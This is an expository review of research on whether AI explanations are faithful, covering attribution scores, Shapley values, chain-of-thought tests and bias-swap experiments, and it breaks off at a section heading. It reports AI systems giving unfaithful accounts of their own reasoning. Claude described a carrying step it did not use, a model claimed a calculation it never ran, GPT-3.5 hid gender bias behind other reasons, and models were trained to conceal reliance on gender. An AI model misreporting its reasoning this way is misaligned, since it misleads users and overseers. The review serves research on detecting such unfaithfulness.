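# Importance and Faithfulness: Does Naming an Influential Factor Make an Explanation Faithful?

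## What faithfulness and importance mean

A bank's model approves a loan because the applicant has low debt and a steady job. The model requires both. The bank then explains that the applicant got the loan because of low debt and a steady job, either of which would have been enough. Both factors did influence the decision, since removing either would have led to a refusal. But the explanation is wrong about how they worked together, and a borrower who relied on it could quit the job, apply again with only low debt, and be refused.

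Researchers who study explanations of machine-learning models call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents how the model reached its output. They call a factor important, or influential, when changing it changes the output. The bank's explanation names the important factors. Many published tests of faithfulness check little more than whether an explanation does this, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough to make it faithful.

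Lenders in the United States face a version of this problem. A creditor that turns down an application must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read the regulations and their purposes as requiring these reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. But a list of reasons can be correct in every item without showing the applicant how the items combined.

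### Faithfulness, importance and plausibility

An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. It may consist of scores, a selection from the input, or text. The usual definition of faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on models that process language, which says that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg also asked what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them, and they found that each group of researchers had answered with its own test. A later survey, *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), still found no agreed formal definition. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, says this is because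 nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions.

Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation only approximates the model, so a determined critic will nearly always find an input on which the two differ. They thought it more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than whether it is faithful at all.

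Importance is how much the output changes when someone removes a factor, replaces it or resamples it (draws a new value for it from other data). The factor might be a field on a loan form, a word, a sentence of written reasoning or a component inside the network. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Llama 2 70B a sentence about three people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and asked whether it followed that the horses were scrawny. The model put 75% on "neutral", meaning that the sentence left the matter open. When the experimenters inserted the word "joyous" to describe the horses, the model put 94.4% on "contradiction". The size of the shift shows that the word mattered, but not what the model did with it.

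Some definitions of faithfulness include importance. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a thesis on models that handle images and text together, defines a faithful natural-language explanation as one that communicates the most important aspects of the model's reasoning process, with nothing irrelevant or contradictory added. The most important aspects could be the most influential inputs or the main steps of the computation, and an explanation might get one right and the other wrong.

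Plausibility is a separate property: how convincing an explanation is to people. Lyu and colleagues distinguish it from faithfulness with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If we instead asked people which features they would use to make the decision, then presented their answer to them as the explanation of the model, they would find it entirely plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model.

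Less extreme cases do more damage. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who is shown a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and who mistakes that explanation for the prediction's real basis. Lyu and colleagues describe a related experiment on attention weights, which are numbers inside a network that people often read as a record of which words it relied on. The experimenters trained a model to place very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions, so a user who inspected the weights would have found nothing to object to.

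A recent result points the same way without any attempt to deceive. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten language models to edit a text just enough to flip their own prediction about it. One version of the prompt told the model to identify the key evidence first. With that prompt the edits fell more often on the words that human annotators had marked as evidence, and they stayed closer to the original text, yet they flipped the prediction less often. The flip rate was the researchers' measure of faithfulness, so they concluded that the prompt made the explanations look better while making them less faithful. (The flip rate is itself a measure of influence, which shows how easily one notion stands in for the other.)

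### What an explanation appears to claim

To ask whether an explanation is accurate, one has to know what it claims, and this depends a good deal on its form.

Attribution methods give each input a score for its share in the output, usually shown as a heat map over a text or a ranked list of features. Jacovi and Goldberg treat heat maps as claims about which parts of the input were more relevant to the decision than others. But Subhash, Chen and colleagues point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) that a list of attributions does not by itself let anyone predict the output from an input. A loan applicant could learn that debt and employment both scored high and still not know what the decision would be without one of them.

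A selected rationale, or highlight, is a subset of the input, such as a few words of a review, marked as important but not scored. It is harder to know what the reader should conclude from a highlight. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists several things a highlight might convey: that the marked text supports the decision, that it is sufficient for the decision, that it contains all the information behind the decision, that the model chose it before deciding, or that the model chose it afterwards.

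Jacovi and Goldberg invent an example of a system in which one component selects words and another predicts from the selected words alone. The input is a friendly review of a film about the history of Iran, whose author is "disappointed" only that the film is short. The selector has learned a correlation between "Iran" and negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative and passes on the word "disappointed", from which the second component predicts a negative review. The final prediction used only "disappointed", yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed it. To check whether real systems of this type could hide decisions in their selections, they trained a separate classifier on the positions of the selected words without the words themselves. For one system, it recovered the decision on film reviews 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. As they acknowledge,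 this shows only that the second component could have used the positions, not that it did.

Self-explanations are explanations that a language model gives of its own output when asked. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three styles: a list of the words that mattered, the input with those words blanked out, and a similar text intended to change the prediction. On the paper's view, the words in a faithful list should substantially affect the prediction. Free-text explanations are less constrained and can name factors, state a rule, recount a sequence of steps, or do all of these in one sentence.

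A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes out Pythagoras's theorem, gets 13 for the third side, and adds the three sides to get 30. Most people would read this as a record of the steps by which the model got to 30, which is a much stronger claim than that 5 and 12 mattered.

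### Factors, rules and procedures

These differences come down to three kinds of claim, which the loan separates fairly well.

A factor claim states that something affected the output, and sometimes how much and in which direction. "Low debt and a steady job counted in favour of the applicant" is a factor claim, and it is true. A rule claim states how the factors combine to give the output. The bank's explanation also included a rule claim, that either reason would have been enough, which is false because the model required both. An explanation can therefore describe every factor correctly and still misstate how they combine.

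Suppose the bank corrects its letter to give the true rule, and adds that the model first checked the debt, found it low, and then checked the job. The added sentence is a procedure claim: it says that the model went through certain steps. It could be false even though the rule is true. The model might instead compare each application as a whole with stored profiles of past borrowers, and the profiles might happen to lead to approval exactly when debt is low and the job is steady. The letter would then predict every applicant's decision correctly but misdescribe how the model reached it.

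In the other direction, the claims do support one another. A full and correct account of the steps determines the rule, and the rule determines which inputs make a difference and when. Experimenters can refute a false rule by trying enough inputs, but changing inputs cannot distinguish two procedures that give the same output for every input. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which all return the same sorted list but work in different ways. The example contradicts an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg had found underlying many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under that assumption, an explanation could not state the right rule but the wrong procedure.

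When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the right factors (the two numbers) and the right rule (add them), but apparently the wrong procedure. It described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) instead found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another determining its last digit, which combined to give 95. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts. Barez and colleagues class the case as omission because the model left out its shortcuts. That seems generous, since the model also reported a carrying step that does not appear in the paths Anthropic described.

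A model's account of its steps can also match its internal computation. When a model needed the square root of 0.64 to solve a problem, Anthropic's researchers found internal features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64, matching its written reasoning. When it needed the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it.

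### Influence of the input and influence of the text

So far, "influence" has meant the influence of something in the input. To test it, someone changes the debt figure and checks whether the decision changes. With language models, researchers also measure how much the text of the explanation influences the answer, and papers often conflate the two kinds of influence.

Suppose the bank uses a language model that writes a paragraph of reasoning about the application and then gives its decision. An experimenter can leave the application alone, change "steady job" to "no steady job" in the paragraph, and let the model finish from there. If the decision changes, the paragraph influenced it. This test works only when the reasoning comes before the decision. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) distinguishes post-hoc explanations, which follow the answer, from chains of thought,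 which precede it. A language model produces its words in sequence, so a sentence written after the answer cannot have affected it. Claude's account of carrying the 1 came after the sum, so it could not have helped with the addition, whether or not it was true.

Siegel and colleagues distinguish "explanatory" from "causal" faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision process, which researchers often test by changing the input. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the generated reasoning. They recommend measuring the two separately. If a capable model can solve a task without written steps, it may be hard to make its answer depend on them. An answer can also depend heavily on text that misinforms readers, if the model uses words in its own way because their meanings gradually drifted or because training rewarded a hidden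 code.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes a related distinction. Editing a chain of thought tests what drives the decision once a certain text is in place. It does not test what produces the explanation once the answer is fixed, including whether the actual cause of the answer influenced the explanation at all.

Other researchers deliberately combine the two. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason at length, counts reasoning as faithful only if its stance stays consistent and it has causal influence. The benchmark tests for influence by inserting altered reasoning and checking whether the model's later reasoning or its answer changes. Barez and colleagues likewise require that the steps in a chain of thought affect the conclusion and that the chain disclose the conclusion's critical causes. A letter that the bank's model wrote after deciding would fail the requirement to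 influence the answer, even if the letter were accurate.

### Four views

Siegel and colleagues propose a measure based on the idea that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it names the factors that influenced the output and leaves out those that did not. Barez and colleagues also require it to describe correctly how the important factors relate to one another in the model's decision, and the bank's first letter fails that standard. A third group holds that an explanation can be accurate even if it did not affect the answer and omits some of what did. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an accurate explanation can omit factors because written reasoning compresses what happens inside the model. Shanklin and colleagues hold that the general requirement of faithfulness does not settle what an explanation claims or which comparisons are relevant to that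 claim, so the standard has to come partly from how people use the explanation, such as to tell an applicant why the bank refused a loan.

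## How importance is measured

Researchers who measure importance differ widely in what they remove and in what they let the model do afterwards. These choices can determine whether a factor gets a high score or none.

### Deleting parts of the input

The simplest measure comes from deleting one part of the input and leaving the rest alone. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model $m$ gives to its original answer $j$ on the input $x$, and let $x \setminus x_i$ be the same input without its $i$-th part, which might be a word or a field on a form. The importance of that part is

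$$m(x)_j - m(x \setminus x_i)_j .$$

Researchers call this a leave-one-out score. Suppose the bank's model, which requires both low debt and a steady job, treats a blank field as a condition not met. For an applicant who meets both conditions, deleting either field lowers the probability of approval from 1 to 0, so each field scores 1. But a leave-one-out score misses any factor that another factor can replace. Suppose a second bank approves anyone who meets at least one of the conditions. Deleting either field no longer changes the outcome for this applicant, because the other condition is enough to secure the loan. Both fields score 0, even though the approval depends on nothing else.

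Deleting several parts together helps with this. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, proposed two scores for a selected rationale $r$:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $m(x \setminus r)_j$ is the probability of the original answer without the rationale, and $m(r)_j$ is its probability when the model is given only the rationale. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on a full film review, 0.35 without the rationale and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, which means that much of the model's confidence depended on those words. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, which means that the model lost almost no confidence when it had only the rationale. A low sufficiency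 score is therefore the good result, which makes the name a little confusing. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, which means that the model became more confident when the rationale was removed.

A rationale can do well on one score and badly on the other. If the rationale is the debt field alone, its sufficiency at the second bank is 0, since low debt is enough to get the loan, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, since the applicant's job would still get the loan if the debt field were removed. At the first bank both scores are 1. Computing both scores for every subset of the fields would show how the fields combine for this applicant, which a ranked list would not.

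Attribution methods score every word rather than selecting a rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues built rationales from the scores. In one version they took as many top-scoring words as people had marked on average in that dataset. In another they took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averaged the results. One of the attribution methods, LIME, fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for many altered copies of a text. On film reviews, its top-ranked words had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for words ranked at random. On reports of medical trials, ranking words by a weaker model's attention weights did no better than chance, scoring −0.002 against −0.001 for random words.

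### Shapley values

Few people could make use of a score for every subset, so attribution methods reduce them to one score per feature. The best-known way to do this is the Shapley value, which *FastSHAP* (2021), a paper about computing it quickly, traces to a method of 1953 for sharing out credit in cooperative games. Slightly simplified from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

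$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

$D$ is the set of all $d$ features. $S$ runs through every group of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is the number of features in the group. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are available, so the bracket on the right is the change that comes from adding feature $i$. The fraction weights that change by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when an applicant's features are revealed one at a time in random order. ($n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, and $0! = 1$.) The Shapley value is therefore the average effect of revealing feature $i$ over all possible orders.

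With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to one that *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) writes out:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,(v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)) + (v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}))\,\big].$$

Feature 1 is debt, feature 2 is the job, and any unknown feature takes its unfavourable value. At the first bank, which requires both, revealing low debt changes nothing if the job is unknown, but turns a refusal into an approval if the job is known. Debt's Shapley value is therefore ½(0 + 1) = ½. At the second bank, which requires only one, revealing low debt secures the loan if the job is unknown and changes nothing if it is known, so debt's value is ½(1 + 0) = ½. The job also gets ½ at both banks. The two rules have the same Shapley values here, although leave-one-out scores distinguished them.

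The values also depend on what replaces an unknown feature, which *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls the baseline. The most common method, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, draws unknown features at random from the data, regardless of the values of the known ones. Suppose half of all applicants have low debt and half have a steady job, independently of each other. The first bank then approves a quarter of applicants, and each factor gets 3/8. The second approves three quarters, and each factor gets 1/8. The applicant and the models are the same as in the last calculation. The values are smaller at the second bank because they always add up to the gap between this applicant's result and the average result, and the average is higher there.

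*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* uses another method, which draws the unknown features only from cases that match the known ones. This can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. For example, suppose a third bank looks only at debt, in a town where half the applicants have low debt and the same half have steady jobs. Drawing the features independently gives debt a credit of ½ and the job 0. Drawing them from matching applicants gives each ¼, because a steady job implies low debt. Editing the job field would never change this bank's decision, so only the first calculation measures influence.

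Any set of scores that add up in this way leaves out how the features combine. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) contrasts such scores with minimal sufficient subsets, which are groups of features that are enough to produce the prediction and include no unnecessary features. The first bank has one such group, debt and job together, while the second has two, debt alone and job alone. In practice, researchers approximate Shapley values because the number of feature groups in the exact calculation doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty.

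### Cutting and editing written reasoning

When the explanation is a chain of thought, the factor is usually a sentence that the model itself wrote. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern for much later work. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, with an average length of four sentences, and then altered the text.

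In the truncation test, researchers cut each reasoning chain after every sentence, starting with an empty chain, and asked the model to answer from what was left. They counted how often the answer matched the one given after the full chain. On algebra word problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. Chains that influenced answers didn't always make them much more accurate. Answers to a set of logic questions depended on the chain more than answers in any other set except algebra, but reasoning raised accuracy on them by only about one percentage point.

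For the second test, another language model rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question states that 30% of a people called the Huhulians own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and asks what share of all Huhulians have at least four. The altered chain used 20% instead of 24%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. The correct answer was 7.2%. A changed answer like this shows that the model used the text. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the mistake or corrected it without saying so.

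The third test replaced the whole chain with rows of dots and measured accuracy. A longer text gives a model more computation before it answers, and Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether this alone explained the benefit of reasoning. The dots didn't improve accuracy on any of the eight tasks. This test measures the effect of length without content, so it can't show which sentence mattered.

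Lanham and colleagues designed each test to rule out one way reasoning can be unfaithful, and considered none of them conclusive. For example, if the answer stays the same after truncation removes half the chain, the missing half may have had no effect, or the model may have gone through the same steps internally without writing them down.

### Unlearning a step

In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to deal with that second possibility by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. They did this because removing a sentence from the text leaves the knowledge in those parameters intact.

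They first let the model answer a question and write out its reasoning, and split the reasoning into sentences. For one sentence at a time, they trained the model further so that it became less likely to produce that sentence's content words, while holding its behaviour steady on four sentences from other questions. They then asked the original and the altered model to answer the question directly, with no written reasoning. If $y$ is the original answer, $M$ the original model and $M^{(i)*}$ the model after unlearning step $i$, the score of the step is

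$$p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)*}),$$

the fall in the probability of the original answer. A stricter score applies to the whole chain, which counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the model's answer.

Unlearning a sentence could easily damage the model in general, so the experiment included controls. Efficacy is the proportional drop in the probability of the unlearned sentence, so a fall from 0.20 to 0.05 would be an efficacy of 0.75. Specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset that the model still answers the same way. The controls also included a broad test of the altered models' general knowledge.

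Tutek and colleagues regard the stricter score as a lower bound on faithfulness. If no answer changes, the unlearning may have missed its target, or the model may have had a second valid route to the answer. If an answer does change and the controls hold, they are confident that the step was faithful. I would draw a weaker conclusion if the step were a procedure claim, because the result shows that the model needed the knowledge the step expresses, but the model could have used that knowledge in another way or order.

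The model also answers without writing any reasoning in this test, so the test can't show whether writing the step had any effect. To apply the result to the chain of thought, Tutek and colleagues assume that a model that gives the same answer with and without written reasoning also reasons the same way internally in both cases. The experiment doesn't check this assumption.

### Resampling and attention suppression

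Models trained to reason at length usually write chains much longer than four sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 chains, averaging 144 sentences each, that one such model wrote for ten hard mathematics problems. They first used a version of truncation, in which they stopped the model just before and just after a sentence, forced an answer 100 times at each point, and compared the two sets of answers. Sentences that carried out calculations had the largest effects.

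But an earlier sentence may have made those calculations inevitable by setting out a plan. Forcing an answer straight after the plan gives the plan no credit, because the model hasn't yet done the work. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. They generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence $S_i$ and 100 from the same point in which the model wrote a fresh sentence $T_i$ and went on from there. The counterfactual importance of $S_i$ is

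$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

$A$ is the final answer with the sentence, $A'$ is the final answer with a fresh one, and $p$ gives the probability of each possible answer. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only the continuations whose fresh sentence differs in meaning from the original, since a paraphrase shows nothing about what happens without it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

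$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

where $a$ runs through the possible answers. It is zero when the distributions match.

By this measure, sentences that make plans or express doubts score higher than calculations. Bogdan and Macar, in a shorter account of the work, describe a problem that asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero of the first digit doesn't count. In sentence 13 the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually exposed the error. When the model wrote something else at that point, it usually ended with a wrong answer. Sentence 13 contains no calculation, so a measure of immediate changes alone could easily miss it.

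Resampling captures the total effect of a sentence, including everything it leads the model to write later. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text fixed and blocked attention to one sentence, so that the model could not draw on it when processing any later token (a unit of text the model reads or writes). They measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. This method gives only the size of an effect, whereas an interchange intervention tests a prediction about the exact new output.

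The two methods agreed weakly about which sentences depended on which, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Bogdan and colleagues call these correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods capture partly different aspects of causation. That seems fair, but it also means neither method is a substitute for the other.

### Advantage

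Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, also resample continuations but follow only one answer. Let $s$ be the prompt together with all the reasoning so far, and let $a$ be the next step. The value $V(s)$ is the probability that the model, continuing from $s$, reaches the same final answer as in its original response. $Q(s,a)$ is that probability once the step is in place. The advantage of the step, a term from reinforcement learning, is the difference:

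$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

One step in their data raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. A negative advantage means that the step made the original answer less likely. (One can also count correct answers instead of matching ones, which measures whether a step helped the model succeed.)

They estimate each probability from 50 continuations. When the true probability is near one half, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.10, which is as large as the smallest effect they wanted to detect. So they search the whole series of estimates for places where the probability moves to a new level and stays there. They call a step consequential only if there is at least a 95% chance that it shifted the probability by more than 0.1, and few steps in their experiments met this criterion.

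Advantage and divergence can disagree even when they are calculated from the same continuations. Suppose that before a step the model reaches answer A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, and that after the step the percentages for B and C are swapped. If the original answer was A, the advantage is zero, but the divergence is about 0.42 (using natural logarithms). Du and colleagues criticize divergence for responding to shifts among irrelevant answers and for having no sign to show whether a step helped. But divergence is the better measure here for finding out whether the step changed the model's behaviour at all.

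### A necessary step with no advantage

Du and colleagues illustrate a deeper difference with a model that evaluates Boolean (true-or-false) expressions. To evaluate "not (true and false)", the model has to work out that "true and false" is false, and then reverse it. The first step is logically necessary, and if the model had written "true and false is true", it might well have ended with the wrong answer. But a capable model gets the expression right from any point in its reasoning. Its chance of reaching the right answer is close to 1 both before and after the step, so the step has zero advantage.

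They don't regard the zero as a flaw. Advantage compares a step with what the model would typically have written at that point, and here it would typically have written the same thing. In the Boolean case, the model's next attempt replaces the missing step, just as the job replaced the debt field in the second bank, where deleting that field changed nothing.

Other measures could give this step different scores. Inserting a mistake might have a large effect, because the model would have to continue from a false statement. Truncation might have no effect if the model can finish the evaluation internally. Counterfactual resampling should give the step a high score, because the method discards continuations that repeat the step. But as Du and colleagues point out, when a model is nearly certain what to write, almost every continuation repeats the step and too few remain for a reliable estimate.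 All of these results could be correct, since they measure the effects of different changes to the text.

### Side effects of removal

All these measures attribute the change in output to the removed factor. But deletion also produces unnatural text, and the model may be reacting to that instead. Lanham and colleagues suspected this when their rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks.

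Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, extended an earlier method that retrains the model on texts with missing words so that it adapts to them. They blanked out the words that an attribution method ranked highest, trained a new model on the result, and compared its performance with that of a model trained on texts with random blanks. If the ranking is good, the first model should do worse. Redundant words can hide this difference. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", the retrained model can still use "liked" after "great" has been removed. Madsen and colleagues therefore recomputed the ranking after each round of blanking, so that "liked" could be removed in the next round. On an artificial problem with four interchangeable informative features, this gave the correct order of removal, while a single ranking did not. However,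 the retrained models differ from the model being explained and may rely on words that it did not use, so the test partly measures what information the dataset contains.

Another approach deletes words at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its attribution score. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this favors methods that give high scores overall. On a text of 100 words, a method whose scores average 0.8 keeps about 80 words and one whose scores average 0.3 keeps about 30, so the first may preserve the output better even if it ranks the words less accurately. The first method also has an advantage in the reverse test, where high-scoring words are the most likely to be removed, because it removes more words. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a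 power that brings their average to a common target. For two words with scores of 0.81 and 0.01 and a target of 0.5, taking square roots gives 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5.

A more direct control compares the chosen words with random ones. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the words that an attribution method ranks highest, normally the top fifth, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

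$$\frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $s(x)$ is the prediction score on the full text, $s(x_r)$ the score when only the chosen words remain, and $s(\varnothing)$ the score on an empty input. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "positive" a score of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", 0.72 for "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone, and 0.50 for no text. Relative to the empty input, the chosen words preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the signal. Basu and Chakraborty repeat the test with 50 random selections of the same size. If the chosen words beat 46 of them, the win rate is 92%. In *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues scored random rankings but without a statistical test, so Basu and Chakraborty's statement that it lacked random baselines isn't quite right.

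In 18 of 56 combinations of model, English dataset and attribution method, the win rate was below 50%, so the supposedly important words did worse than random ones. Which method did better also depended on how many words were kept. On German text with the model GPT-2, gradients (which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word) beat attention by 54.5% to 47.2% when the top tenth of words remained, but attention won by 66.6% to 42.0% when half remained.

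Basu and Chakraborty also compared two ways of removing the other words: deleting them, or replacing them with passages from other examples in the dataset. For attention scores from Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, a gap of 44 percentage points. This was an extreme case. The median gap on short texts was 1.7 points, and on the same task the two methods gave almost identical results for the model Qwen 2.5. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate. For Llama 3.2, it was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement.

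Basu and Chakraborty claim that matched random baselines cancel the artefacts of unnatural input. Their own results suggest this claim is too strong, because both the 86.4% and the 42.6% already come from comparisons with random words under the same treatment. The baseline controls for the average damage, but the chosen words still have different surroundings under deletion and replacement. Replacement surrounds them with borrowed text, which can contain evidence for a different answer that they have to outweigh. With deletion, they only have to support the prediction on their own.

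## The view that faithfulness is a matter of influence

Some researchers hold that an explanation is faithful to the extent that the factors it mentions match the factors that influenced the answer. They can check this by measuring what influenced the answer and comparing the results with the explanation.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example of what the comparison can reveal in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a man of 54 or a woman of 26 was better qualified to be a nurse, and over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. In its explanations it often cited the candidates' skills and ages but never their genders. When they swapped the genders and left everything else alone, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, again without mentioning gender. In one explanation it had praised the younger woman's problem-solving skills, and in another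 the older woman's experience. Either explanation would convince most readers, and the bias became visible only when the genders were swapped.

The test needed only the model's answers and explanations, so researchers can apply it to the many widely used models whose internals companies keep secret. It also keeps faithfulness separate from plausibility, since nobody has to judge whether the explanation sounds right. A lender that has to give reasons for refusing a loan could test its own model in the same way.

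The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation also supports this view. On this account, one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding other causes fixed, would change the second. Explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on. Swapping the candidates' genders is an intervention in this sense, and it shows that the model's choice depended on gender.

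But Woodward thinks a good explanation should both identify what an outcome depends on and let people work out how the outcome would have been different if those things had been different. His account therefore supports testing explanations by intervention, but it sets a higher standard than most of the tests that follow.

### Citing factors in proportion to their effects

Siegel and colleagues built their measure on an earlier one, the counterfactual test of Atanasova and colleagues (2023). In that test, an experimenter inserts a word into the input, and if the model's prediction changes, its new explanation should mention the word. Siegel and colleagues objected that the test counts a word only if it changes the prediction. On a yes-or-no question, a word that lowers the model's confidence in its answer from 95% to 55% doesn't count, while one that lowers it from 51% to 49% counts in full.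 A model can also pass the test by repeating the whole input in every explanation, because an explanation fails only if it omits the inserted word.

Their correlational counterfactual test records how much each inserted word shifts the model's probabilities in total and whether the explanation mentions that word. The score is the correlation between the two over many insertions. A model scores well if it mentions the words that caused large shifts and leaves out the others, so repeating everything no longer helps. They tested Llama 2 models on three language tasks and found that the measure captured aspects of faithfulness that the earlier test missed.

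Matton and colleagues work with concepts, such as a candidate's age, because explanations tend to refer to these rather than to single words. They use a second language model, GPT-4o, to list the concepts in a question and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They define the causal effect of a concept $C$ on the answer to a question $x$ as

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V'|} \sum_{c' \in V'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,P(Y \mid x_{C \to c'}) \;\|\; P(Y \mid x)\,\big].$$

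$V'$ is the set of alternative values for the concept, $x_{C \to c'}$ is the question with the concept changed to $c'$, and $P(Y \mid x)$ is the probability of each answer $Y$. The causal effect is the average divergence between the answers before and after the concept is changed. The explanation-implied effect is how often the model's explanations present the concept as having affected the answer, averaged over the original question and its altered versions.

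The model's faithfulness on a question is the Pearson correlation between these two quantities across the question's concepts. This correlation runs from −1 to 1, and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. A dataset's score is the average over its questions. Most questions contain only a few concepts, and Matton and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each version, so they estimated the scores with a statistical model that pools information across questions.

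Suppose the causal effects for one loan applicant are 0.6 for debt, 0.3 for the job and 0.0 for the postcode, and the explanations cite these factors at rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Each citation rate is 0.1 plus four thirds of the effect, so the correlation is 1. It would still be 1 if each rate were a tenth as high (0.09, 0.05 and 0.01), although at least 85% of the explanations would then mention none of the three factors.

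Explanations can also get a perfect score while misstating the direction of each effect. The divergence has no sign, so explanations that said low debt had counted against the applicant would score just as well. The score also doesn't depend on how the factors combine. "Both were required" and "either would have been enough" cite the same two factors at the same rates, so the misleading bank letter described at the start would get a perfect score.

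The score can even penalize a correct letter. At the second bank, where either condition is enough, changing one concept at a time does not change the decision for an applicant who meets both, so a letter that correctly named debt and employment would get no credit for either. Matton and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with correlated concepts and suggest changing several concepts together in future work.

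### What the correlations found

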